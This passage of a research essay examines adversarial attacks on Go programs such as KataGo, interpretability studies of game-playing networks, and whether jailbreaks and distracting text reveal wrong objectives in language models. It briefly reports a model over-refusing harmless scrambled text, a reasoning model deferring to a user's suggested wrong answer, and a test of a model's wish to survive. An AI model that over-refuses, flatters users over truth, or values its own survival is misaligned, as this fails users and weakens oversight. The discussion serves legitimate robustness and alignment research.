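Wu attributed the miscounted liberties to convolutional networks having to pass information around a ring from neighbour to neighbour. Each layer of a vision transformer can directly combine information from any two parts of the board. If convolution were the whole cause, a transformer should judge rings correctly.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a 16-layer transformer that divides the board into squares of two by two points. They kept KataGo's inputs and output heads, and trained the program from scratch by self-play for the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 GPU. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed more search to play equally well. They estimate that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. FAR AI's *Vision transformer*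 reports that the program won two of its three games against professionals.

The original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The total of 467% in the table overstates the compute this attack required, because most of it went into the original adversary. The retraining itself took 409 days, less than the transformer's own training. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest of the new attacks to carry out.

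The program's mistake again depends on whether the ring is closed. Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they exchanged one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Wu's test of the same kind on KataGo, which has a different network design, had the same result. With 2,048 visits, the transformer program also evaluated the closed ring correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance.

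Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, though it might still contribute. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in a similar way. It became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a program that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This design substantially reduced an attack's average success rate from about 70%, but not to zero. According to Tseng and colleagues, that test used ring positions from the original attack, and KataGo's history shows that a network can do well on known positions and still lose to a retrained adversary.

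A 16-layer transformer might also be too shallow to analyse a whole board. If so, it should do much better on small boards, but the retrained adversary beat it on 13-by-13 boards too. A much deeper transformer could still behave differently.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably either AlphaZero-style self-play or deep learning more generally. FAR AI's blog post *Beyond the Board* adds that the strategic nature of Go may be partly responsible. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because the transformer also learned by self-play and so saw few rings. A better test would be to train one network on a very large and varied set of ring positions, with correct results supplied from outside. If it learned to judge new kinds of ring, the main problem would be the lack of examples in self-play; otherwise, the problem would lie more in how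 networks learn.

### KataGo's networks since May 2024

The KataGo project began releasing larger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues tested only the smaller networks because the larger ones would have required changes to their software. Nobody appears to have published results for an adversary trained against any KataGo network released since then.

KataGo's design is also changing, since a recent major release added support for transformer networks.

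The earlier transformer's losses don't establish how well a KataGo transformer would do. That program had trained only briefly and on none of the hand-written ring positions, whereas a transformer trained in KataGo's main run could learn from them. But KataGo's convolutional networks had also trained on such positions and still lost to new variants. A first test could take fairly little compute. Researchers could run the adversary that beat the May 2024 network, unchanged, against a current network. If the adversary failed, they could retrain it for a few hundred days of compute.

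### Whether a wrong aim could produce the same pattern

The losses to new variants are to be expected if the network learns about rings piece by piece instead of acquiring a general rule. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists many ways rings can differ. A ring can have a large eye, a small eye or none, and the stones inside it can be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring can be racing to capture an outside group, making eyes of its own, or both, and its connections can be solid or loose. These four features give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, before counting differences in size, liberties or kos.

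Ordinary groups can differ in as many ways as rings, but they come up often in self-play. Wu thinks what the network learns from ordinary groups carries over poorly to rings. An adversary needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges, and then has little reason to look for others.

Hand-written positions have worked better for the Flying Dagger, the complicated corner opening. Early KataGo networks played it badly until the developers added positions from it to the training games. The transformer program, which had not trained on those positions, misplayed the opening and lost its only game against a professional. The opening always starts from nearly the same stones in a corner, so examples can cover it more completely than they can cover rings. The fix may also have been tested less severely, since no published adversary seems to have targeted this opening.

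A wrong aim could also survive this kind of training. Suppose a network had learned to value something other than winning, and this made it neglect its rings. Training on one kind of ring might teach it an exception for that kind and leave the aim otherwise unchanged. It would then lose to variants, as KataGo did.

Putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the *CoinRun* agents' behaviour, whereas playing 18% of games against an adversary didn't protect KataGo's network from new rings. This difference doesn't rule out a single wrong aim as the cause of all KataGo's losses, even though training might be expected to correct such an aim more widely. The comparison isn't fair, because the *CoinRun* levels showed the agents the coin in many different places, while each adversary showed the network only a few kinds of ring. Agents that had seen the coin in just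 one new place might also have learned an exception instead of learning to go to the coin.

The details of the variants are a bigger problem for the wrong-aim view. After nine rounds, the network usually defended a ring with kos inside it but often failed to defend one around a diamond of four stones. It would lose the game if it lost either ring. A wrong aim could explain this only if it included saving one ring and not the other, and nobody has suggested why training would produce such an aim. To explain it as misjudgement, we need only assume that the network recognises the danger in familiar shapes and misses it in unfamiliar ones.

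If the misjudgement view is right, the network's estimates should also be wrong in the same positions as its moves. This was the case in the gift attack, and the transformer program badly overestimated its chances in the closed ring on the small board. Tseng and colleagues don't report any retrained network that correctly predicted the capture of its ring and still played elsewhere, though they weren't specifically looking for one.

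Piecemeal learning fits a network with no overall aim equally well. Each round of training might add a rule such as "capture the inner group when the ring has this shape" without changing any general estimate of when rings are in danger. The network would then defend the same rings and lose to the same variants as one that had learned to estimate the danger separately for each shape.

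## What has been found inside the networks

It is hard to tell from games alone whether a program's mistakes come from misjudgement or from reliance on a collection of local rules. Some researchers have therefore looked at activations, the numbers that a network calculates at each layer while it evaluates a position.

To show that a network has an internal objective, researchers would have to find a representation of the goal it works towards, and show that the program competently pursues a different goal when they alter that representation. Suppose some activations in a Go network represented the goal of keeping the stones in one corner alive. If researchers changed them to represent the same goal for another corner, the program should start defending that corner skilfully, even if that meant losing the game, while still predicting correctly who will own each point.

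A faulty concept, by contrast, would represent a fact about the board, such as how many eyes a group has, and would be wrong when the group forms a ring. Correcting it should correct both the network's predictions and its moves.

Comparing a network's activations on two similar positions shows only where its calculations differ. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple model that predicts some fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the fact, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. One way is activation patching, which copies activations from one position into the network's evaluation of another.

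### KataGo's activations on rings

Wang and colleagues ran their main KataGo victim without search and compared its activations on pairs of nearly identical boards. One board in each pair had a closed ring. On the other, they had broken the ring by swapping the colours of one or two stones or moving a stone one space. These edits changed the score by at most a point and did not change the best move or which groups lived or died.

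Researchers compared three pairs of Go positions, each with a closed and a broken version of a ring of stones: a simple board built by hand, a position from a game that one of the team played against KataGo, and one adapted from a game against the adversary. The ring was already dead in the first two pairs, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the closed and broken versions very differently. The ring in the third pair was alive.

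Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. In the position from the team member's game, the two boards produced fairly similar activations at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Two of them, labelled M4 and K15, differed across the entire board. The same two stood out in the other pairs, though more faintly where the ring was alive. As a check, Wang and colleagues moved a stone on a board where the ring was already broken, and the two channels showed nothing unusual.

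They also gave one board with a closed ring to both the victim and a later network that had trained on ring positions. M4 and K15 again differed greatly between the two networks. The extra training had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

These results are correlations and don't explain the error. The network calculates its evaluation from its activations, so whatever causes the error, some activations must change when breaking the ring changes the evaluation. M4 and K15 might count eyes or liberties, but they might instead encode the conclusion that KataGo is winning. The differences cover the whole board instead of only the ring, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, as one might expect if the channels encode that conclusion. If they do encode it, training on rings would change them in the same way as breaking the ring, because both correct the evaluation.

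The check with the broken ring doesn't rule this out, because moving the stone didn't change the state of the game. A better check would compare two boards without rings that the network evaluates very differently. If M4 and K15 also differed between those boards, they would probably have no special connection with rings.

Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause of the error, which may start earlier in the network. They compared nine networks from successive stages of KataGo's training, the last two of which had trained on rings. On a ring position, the latest network began to diverge from the victim after about layer 11, and the difference became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22.

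Tseng and colleagues write that leading Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. The activations suggest a more limited failure, at least in this network. Closing the ring changes the network's calculations a great deal, so the network is sensitive to the shape but evaluates it incorrectly.

### Concepts that do not reveal a goal

Game-playing networks represent many of the facts that human players care about. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that people don't already have. The team kept the ones it could teach to another program, then tested whether four leading grandmasters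 could learn them from example positions.

The same concepts appear in networks trained in different ways. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 games of Go with human comments. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position mentioned a term such as ko or atari (the threat to capture a group with one liberty left). The probes could predict such terms both for a network that had learned by imitation and for one that had learned from rewards.

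Wu describes a similar case in a comment on Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). He had trained a small network only to predict human moves, not the score or the winner, and it developed a map of the board that looked like predicted territory. Finding a map of territory inside KataGo would therefore not show that KataGo aims for territory.

Du's own study goes beyond probing by changing activations in Leela Zero, a Go network, to examine how it evaluates ladders. A breaker is a defender's stone in the path of a ladder. It can let the defender escape, so the attacker shouldn't continue the ladder. Du chose Leela Zero partly because, unlike KataGo, it has no extra input for ladders and must compute them from the stones.

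Du made 50 pairs of boards with and without a breaker. Leela Zero's policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the evaluation of the boards without one, and measured how much of the difference this produced:

$$E=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

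A value of 0 means that the copied activations had no effect, and 1 means that they accounted for the full difference. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers changed just 1,805 numbers but gave a value of 0.799, which corresponds to a fall in the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel gave 0.157.

This is good evidence that the network uses a specific piece of information about the board. But channel 118 doesn't represent ladders as a person understands them. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the suggested moves changed completely but the channel stayed nearly the same. The channel also works for only one of the four directions a ladder can run, and the other directions seem to have similar channels. Leela Zero was much worse at judging ladders that started out shorter or longer than the ones Du used. So a network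 can handle ordinary ladders with several narrow detectors and no general concept, which is also how KataGo's retrained networks seem to handle rings.

Knowing how a network stores information can also reveal unnoticed mistakes. Du found that Leela Zero calculates the probability of passing mainly from activations along the top edge of the board, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. Du predicted that a board with several attractive moves in that row would make the network more likely to pass. On such a board, the network was two to three times as likely to pass as on rotated copies of the same board, although rotation makes no difference in Go.

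### Networks that look ahead

Hubinger and colleagues' argument about learned objectives concerns networks that search for plans, so finding concepts inside a network is not enough to support it. Some game-playing networks do look ahead to future moves without an external search.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each square. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They numbered the moves in each solution, so move 1 is the player's first move, move 2 is the opponent's reply, and move 3 is the player's next move.

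They then changed one detail of each board in a way that changed the network's top choice of first move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They copied activations from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying the square where move 3 would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square where move 1 lands, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of at most 0.55.

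They also found a connection that often carries information from the landing square of move 3 back to that of move 1. Cutting it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where move 3 would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These puzzles favour look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, moves 1 and 2 land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

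Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. Neither study identifies an objective that the network uses to choose between lines.

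A network can also look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network seems to find the solution and then lose it. According to its subtitle, what the network learned in training overrides its look-ahead.

KataGo's middle layers might similarly detect the danger to a ring, only for the later layers to discard it. Researchers could test this by feeding activations from each layer straight into the policy head and seeing whether the move that saves the ring appears and then disappears. Du did this with Leela Zero in ordinary positions. The best moves already stood out at layer 10, although the output as a whole didn't resemble the final one until after layer 30.

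### A planner for a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and can make a level unsolvable with one bad push. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on levels with four boxes, then trained probes to predict its future actions. They tested whether the network used this information by changing its activations until a probe gave a different prediction. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the probe's list of weights, the edit is

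$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^{2}}\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot p)$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading $h\cdot p$ to a chosen level $\alpha$. For example, if $h=(0,1)$ and $p=(3,4)$, the reading is 4. To raise it to 30, the edit adds $\frac{26}{25}p$, which gives $h'=(3.12,\,5.16)$.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended |
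|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box the player will move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target the player will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The second and third probes predict the network's behaviour fairly well, but editing what they read rarely changes that behaviour. The box directions are much closer to a plan that the network follows. The probe for these directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't push a box into an obvious dead end, the success rate of edits using that probe rose from 49.3% to 82.5%.

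The edits changed the network's plan, but apparently not its goal. It seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck, and once the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on it, it usually formed a better one and followed it. A program that aims to solve the level would be expected to behave this way. But the researchers changed the activations at only one square, so the rest of the network still contained information that contradicted the edit, which could also explain why it resisted or recovered.

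Researchers looked inside a game-playing network for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. It may instead improve a single plan step by step. Giving the network six extra steps to compute before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, so more computation can improve a program's play even without a separate search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism in a Sokoban network in more detail.

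### A maze agent with a movable target

Researchers have come closest to locating a goal in an agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments on goal misgeneralisation. The agent had trained in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested a maze-solving agent in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the fork. The agent therefore did not pursue a single goal in every maze, and its choice of target depended partly on the layout.

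About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations near the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

They then raised one of that layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen place in one of the channels. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It still had to find its way there through the maze, so the edit redirected a skill it already had. This comes close to meeting the test for an internal objective.

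But the edits gave only partial control over the agent. In small mazes with no cheese, the agent's probability of taking the correct next step towards the chosen square averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a constant probability of 0.647, an agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. The agent was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Real cheese attracted it more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other mechanisms for finding cheese.

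It is also unclear whether the edits changed the agent's goal. The channels represent where the cheese is, so moving the high activation could give the agent a false belief about the cheese's location and leave its goal of reaching cheese unchanged. Another edit by Mini and colleagues supports this reading. When they subtracted the difference that the cheese makes to the activations, the agent often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the same difference didn't make the agent seek cheese more strongly, though one might expect it to if the edit controlled how much the agent valued cheese.

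The researchers also found an edit that made the agent more likely to go to the top right corner, which contains no visible object. But they derived this edit by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable corner was higher up, so it too may have changed how the network represented the maze.

### The missing experiment on KataGo

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that edits KataGo's activations while it evaluates a ring. The simplest experiment would copy channels M4 and K15 from a board with a broken ring into the network's evaluation of the same board with the ring closed. Du's measure would work here with the chance of winning instead of the log probability. Suppose the network gives the ring's owner a 90% chance of winning when the ring is closed and 10% when it is broken. If the copied channels lowered the estimate from 90% to 20%, they would account for 70 of the 80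 percentage points, or 0.875 of the difference.

A high score would show that the error passes through these channels, but not that it starts there. If the channels only carry the conclusion that KataGo is winning, replacing that conclusion would change the estimate even if the error started earlier. Researchers would therefore also have to patch earlier layers and check that the ownership prediction changed for the ring but not for unrelated groups.

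They would also need different boards. In Wang and colleagues' pairs, the ring is either already lost or safe, so correcting the network's estimate shouldn't change its move. Testing whether a correction changes the move requires a position where the ring is in danger but can still be saved, and where the network would normally play elsewhere.

In his comments on Du's post, Wu recommends studying eyes before liberties. Strong players consider how many moves the opponent would really need to capture a group, which can depend on kos and on which group it is fighting, rather than just counting its empty neighbouring points. Eyes are simpler because a network only has to count to two. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect than overcounting eyes, since a surrounded group with many liberties can still die. KataGo also receives some liberty counts as input, so an experiment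 on liberties would have to separate those from whatever the network calculates itself.

Researchers could train a probe to count eyes in ordinary groups, then check whether it counts two in a ring that has only one. If it does, they could use an edit like Taufeeque and colleagues' to reduce the count to one. If the edit corrected both the network's predictions and its move, that would be direct evidence that a faulty concept causes the losses.

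Evidence of a wrong goal would require a different edit that changed what the network's moves achieved but left its predictions accurate. It might, for example, make the policy head keep a large group alive in positions where the value head correctly predicts that doing so will lose the game. Failing to find such an edit would be only weak evidence that there is no such goal. Mini and colleagues didn't find all the mechanisms that drew their agent to the cheese, even though its network had only 3.5 million parameters, compared with 47 million in Leela Zero's largest.

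## Whether adversarial failures of language models show a wrong objective

Large language models also fail on inputs that would give most people little trouble. Some inputs make a model fail at a task it can normally do. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematics problem can lead the model to a wrong answer. Other inputs get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. This second kind of failure looks more like goal misgeneralisation, because the model may carry out the forbidden task competently. But in both cases the model could have pursued the wrong goal, misjudged its situation, or had no stable goal.

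### How language models differ from Go programs

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict text, then use later stages of training to reward answers that people prefer, refusals of dangerous requests, and correct solutions to problems that a program can check. This training has no single measure of success like winning in Go, and the things that developers reward can conflict. For example, helpfulness conflicts with caution when someone asks for help with something dangerous. Before saying that a model pursued the wrong objective, one has to decide which objective should have come first.

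Language models also receive far more varied inputs than KataGo, which receives a board position and a set of rules. A sentence in a prompt could be a fact, an instruction or an irrelevant remark, and the model has to work out which.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Like search, this often gives better results with more computation. But KataGo's search can check some of its results against the rules of Go, while in a reasoning model the same network writes and judges the steps, and nothing else checks them unless the model uses a tool such as a calculator. These models also have no written utility function for researchers to read, so any objective would have to be inside the network.

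### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched automatically for additions to mathematics problems that lead models to wrong answers. One model proposed the additions, which were tested on DeepSeek V3 because it is cheaper to run than a reasoning model. For 574 of the 1,618 problems V3 had originally solved, the search found an addition that made it fail. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also appeared to fail on about 114 of these altered problems. When people checked those 114, only 60% still had the same meaning as the original, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of that group, leaving roughly 55 genuine failures.

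The researchers then chose three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. They added these to 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8%, about 2.8 times its usual rate.

These figures are less dramatic than they look. The 4.5% is the share of problems on which at least one of the three sentences led to an error. Three independent attempts, each with a 1.5% chance of error, would produce at least one error in $1-0.985^3\approx4.4\%$ of cases, and Rajeev and colleagues don't explain whether their baseline allows for this. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the results list them in the same order as the examples, the cat sentence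 had no effect on R1's error rate, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reported that phrases like the one about cats tripled error rates.

The suggested answer had the largest effect on R1, and one of R1's responses shows how a suggestion could mislead a model. The problem asks for the length of one side of a triangle, which is 61, and R1 solved it when no answer was suggested. When 175 was suggested, R1 misapplied a theorem about circles and got 94, then found that this led to contradictions. It then answered 175, giving the reason that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". R1 may have mistaken the suggestion for a hint from someone who knew the answer, or it may have learned to prefer agreeing with the user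 to being right. The response is consistent with both explanations, but neither is needed to explain the ordinary mathematical error it began with.

### Later tests with distracting text

Other researchers have since found larger effects with more distracting material. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They added irrelevant material to the questions, either up to five sentences containing numbers or pieces of computer code. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length about questions with numerical distractors.

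The models' written reasoning suggests that they made this mistake because they were trying to use everything in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. That habit would help on most exam problems, where the numbers given usually matter. OpenAI's o3 made a different mistake on questions that resembled famous paradoxes. It did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise, which suggests that it had taken the familiar wording as a sign of a difficult problem.

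Both mistakes resemble KataGo's under the misjudgement view, which holds that a rule that works in nearly all ordinary cases failed in a rare one. Another result supports this view more directly. When Gema and colleagues had models predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant features. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The examples provided evidence about which features mattered, without retraining the models or changing their task. It is unclear why this evidence would have helped if the models had been pursuing something other than accurate predictions.

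Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested models on eleven sets of tasks, from answering questions about documents to using software tools. They added either a random document, an unrelated chat, or text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Text resembling the question |
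|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated version | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |

The abstract reports a fall of up to 80%, but that figure is for a model with only eight billion parameters. The averages are harmonic means, which give low scores a large weight, so the figure also depends heavily on one tool-use score that dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that score, the fall would be about 51%.

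Text that resembles the question is also a less clear test than a remark about cats, because it can contain plausible but false information that might mislead a person too. With such text, Gemini's score on difficult mathematics problems fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, but its score on one set of questions about documents fell from 84 to 33. It apparently had more trouble identifying which text to rely on than reasoning despite a distraction.

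The newest models in these studies cope well with some harmless changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, and nearly always explained how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for open-weight models. However, these changes were fixed in advance, without a search for the ones that would hurt a particular model most. KataGo's retrained networks also did well against known attacks but then lost to new adversaries.

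Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% in the same tests, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model was bad at unscrambling text. If the filters are separate programs, the refusals may not be evidence about the model's own objective. Similarly, KataGo's default setting against early passes made it look as if its objective wasn't to win.

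### When a model does what it was trained to refuse

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how often safety-trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes refused harmful requests. Before any attack, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, refused about 56%, and the largest they tested, with 14 billion, refused about 98%. They then attacked each model using only the requests it had refused, so that they wouldn't count requests it answered without an attack. The attack succeeded less often on each larger model.

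A successful attack could mean that the model no longer recognised the request as harmful, or that it did recognise the harm but something else outweighed it. Suppose a model refuses whenever

$$q\,h>b$$

where $q$ is the probability it gives that its answer would do harm, $h$ is the weight it puts on avoiding harm, and $b$ is the weight it puts on giving users what they ask for. With $q=0.9$, $h=1$ and $b=0.5$, it refuses. An attack that lowers $q$ to 0.4 makes the model comply because it has a mistaken view of the request. An attack that leaves $q$ at 0.9 and raises $b$ to 1 also makes it comply, but in this case because its aim of avoiding harm was too weak. As with KataGo's value estimates, the behaviour alone doesn't reveal which quantity changed.

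Researchers could separate these by measuring $q$ on its own. They could leave the attack in place and ask the model whether the request is harmful. If it gives the wrong answer, it has probably misjudged the request, and if it gives the right answer but complies anyway, the aim is probably weak. However, asking a different question changes the input and may disrupt the attack. To avoid this problem, researchers could train a probe to detect harmfulness in ordinary requests, then check whether its reading changes when an attack succeeds.

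The formula assumes that the model has a stable aim, so that $h$ and $b$ stay roughly the same from one conversation to the next. Researchers could test this by estimating the ratio of $h$ to $b$ from some conversations and using it to predict refusals in others. If rewordings that change neither the harm nor the user's need often reversed the model's decision, no single pair of weights would fit, and saying that the model aims to avoid harm would not help much to predict what it does.

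Some of Howe and colleagues' other results show that an attack can succeed without a weak aim to exploit. Most of their experiments used classifiers, language models that they had trained to give one of two labels, such as whether an email is spam. Spam classifiers have no user to please, and even the smallest was right on at least 98% of ordinary emails, yet added text could still make them give the wrong label. The same attacks worked on classifiers that judged replies for harmlessness, although these were right only about 59% to 71% of the time before the attack. So an attack can corrupt a judgement of harm directly. This doesn't show that attacks on chatbots usually work this way, because the attacker searches for any text that produces the forbidden answer, regardless of how it does so.

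Language models also sometimes change a correct answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which reasoning models answered correctly and then received a short message doubting the answer. Their accuracy fell noticeably. The models had evidently been able to find the right answer, so they either treated the doubt as evidence or gave in to it. A test could attribute the doubt to an expert in some prompts and to someone who is guessing in others. A model that treats doubt as evidence should change its answer more often for the expert.

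Lee and colleagues think that distracting text can make models misaligned even if nobody intends it to. On one of their tests, about a model's wish to survive, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for acceptable answers fell from 84.4 to 53.7 when an unrelated chat came first. But a model that had consistently begun to value its own survival should score close to zero. The same chats also cut Gemini's score on a customer-service task from 74.8 to 40, so general confusion could explain both results. They also report that random text cut Gemini's score on a test of social bias from 94 to 60.5, but their table lists 90 for random documents and 60.5 only for text that resembled the question. That text may have contained misleading evidence about the people in the question.

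### Whether larger models are more robust

Size helps less reliably when developers haven't trained a model to resist attacks. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest classifier in one model family almost every time, and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. When models had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Howe and colleagues think refusals improved more steadily with size because larger models need fewer examples to learn from safety training.

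On several classification tasks, five rounds of their adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The attacker searched for new text against each retrained model, which is a stricter test than replaying old attacks. When the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different part of the message, larger spam classifiers kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones kept less. No size of model reliably resisted text placed somewhere very different.

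Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. If $D$ is the compute that the defender spends on adversarial training, the compute that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate follows roughly

$$A=k\,D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.8, for example, doubling the compute used for defence would increase the compute needed for an attack by only 74%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often. The value of $k$ was larger for larger models. If this trend continued, a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend, but the largest classifiers in these experiments were far from that point.

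The most capable model is not always the most robust to distracting text. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than gpt-oss-120b when nothing was added, but text resembling the question lowered Gemini's average score by 38% and gpt-oss-120b's by 30%.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Search reduced KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack but did not end them. Longer reasoning sometimes helps language models and sometimes makes their errors worse.

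In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt, where an attacker could write anything, for instance to make the model answer 42. According to Howe and colleagues, the results suggest that more reasoning time can reliably improve robustness. *DAGGER* (2026) also found that reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones on mathematics problems with distractors, though they still lost 14 to 20 percentage points and wrote about five times as much. But training in reasoning doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most robust model, while several others dropped to almost zero on one set of questions.

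The evidence on the other side consists of Claude Opus 4's errors on trivial questions and Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy declined as models reasoned for longer about prompts with distracting text. Some of this evidence is only a correlation. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers, but only when the researchers did not set the length. A model may write more when it is already failing to solve a problem, so the error could explain the length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell with more reasoning when the researchers set the amount, which is better evidence that the reasoning caused the errors.

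The two sets of results may be compatible. In the tests where reasoning helped most clearly, the prompt specified which text to ignore, and a model with more time could apply that instruction more carefully. In the trivial counting questions, the model had to work out what was relevant, and more time gave it more chances to find a use for the distractor. This is less of a problem for a Go program's search, because looking further ahead eventually reaches positions where the ring is gone.

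Outside tools don't necessarily solve this either. When Lee and colleagues gave models tools such as document search and a calculator, scores rose on clean prompts but fell on prompts with distracting text. The models tended to rely on whatever the tools returned, and the distracting text influenced which tools they used.

### Whether the Go result is a warning or a curiosity

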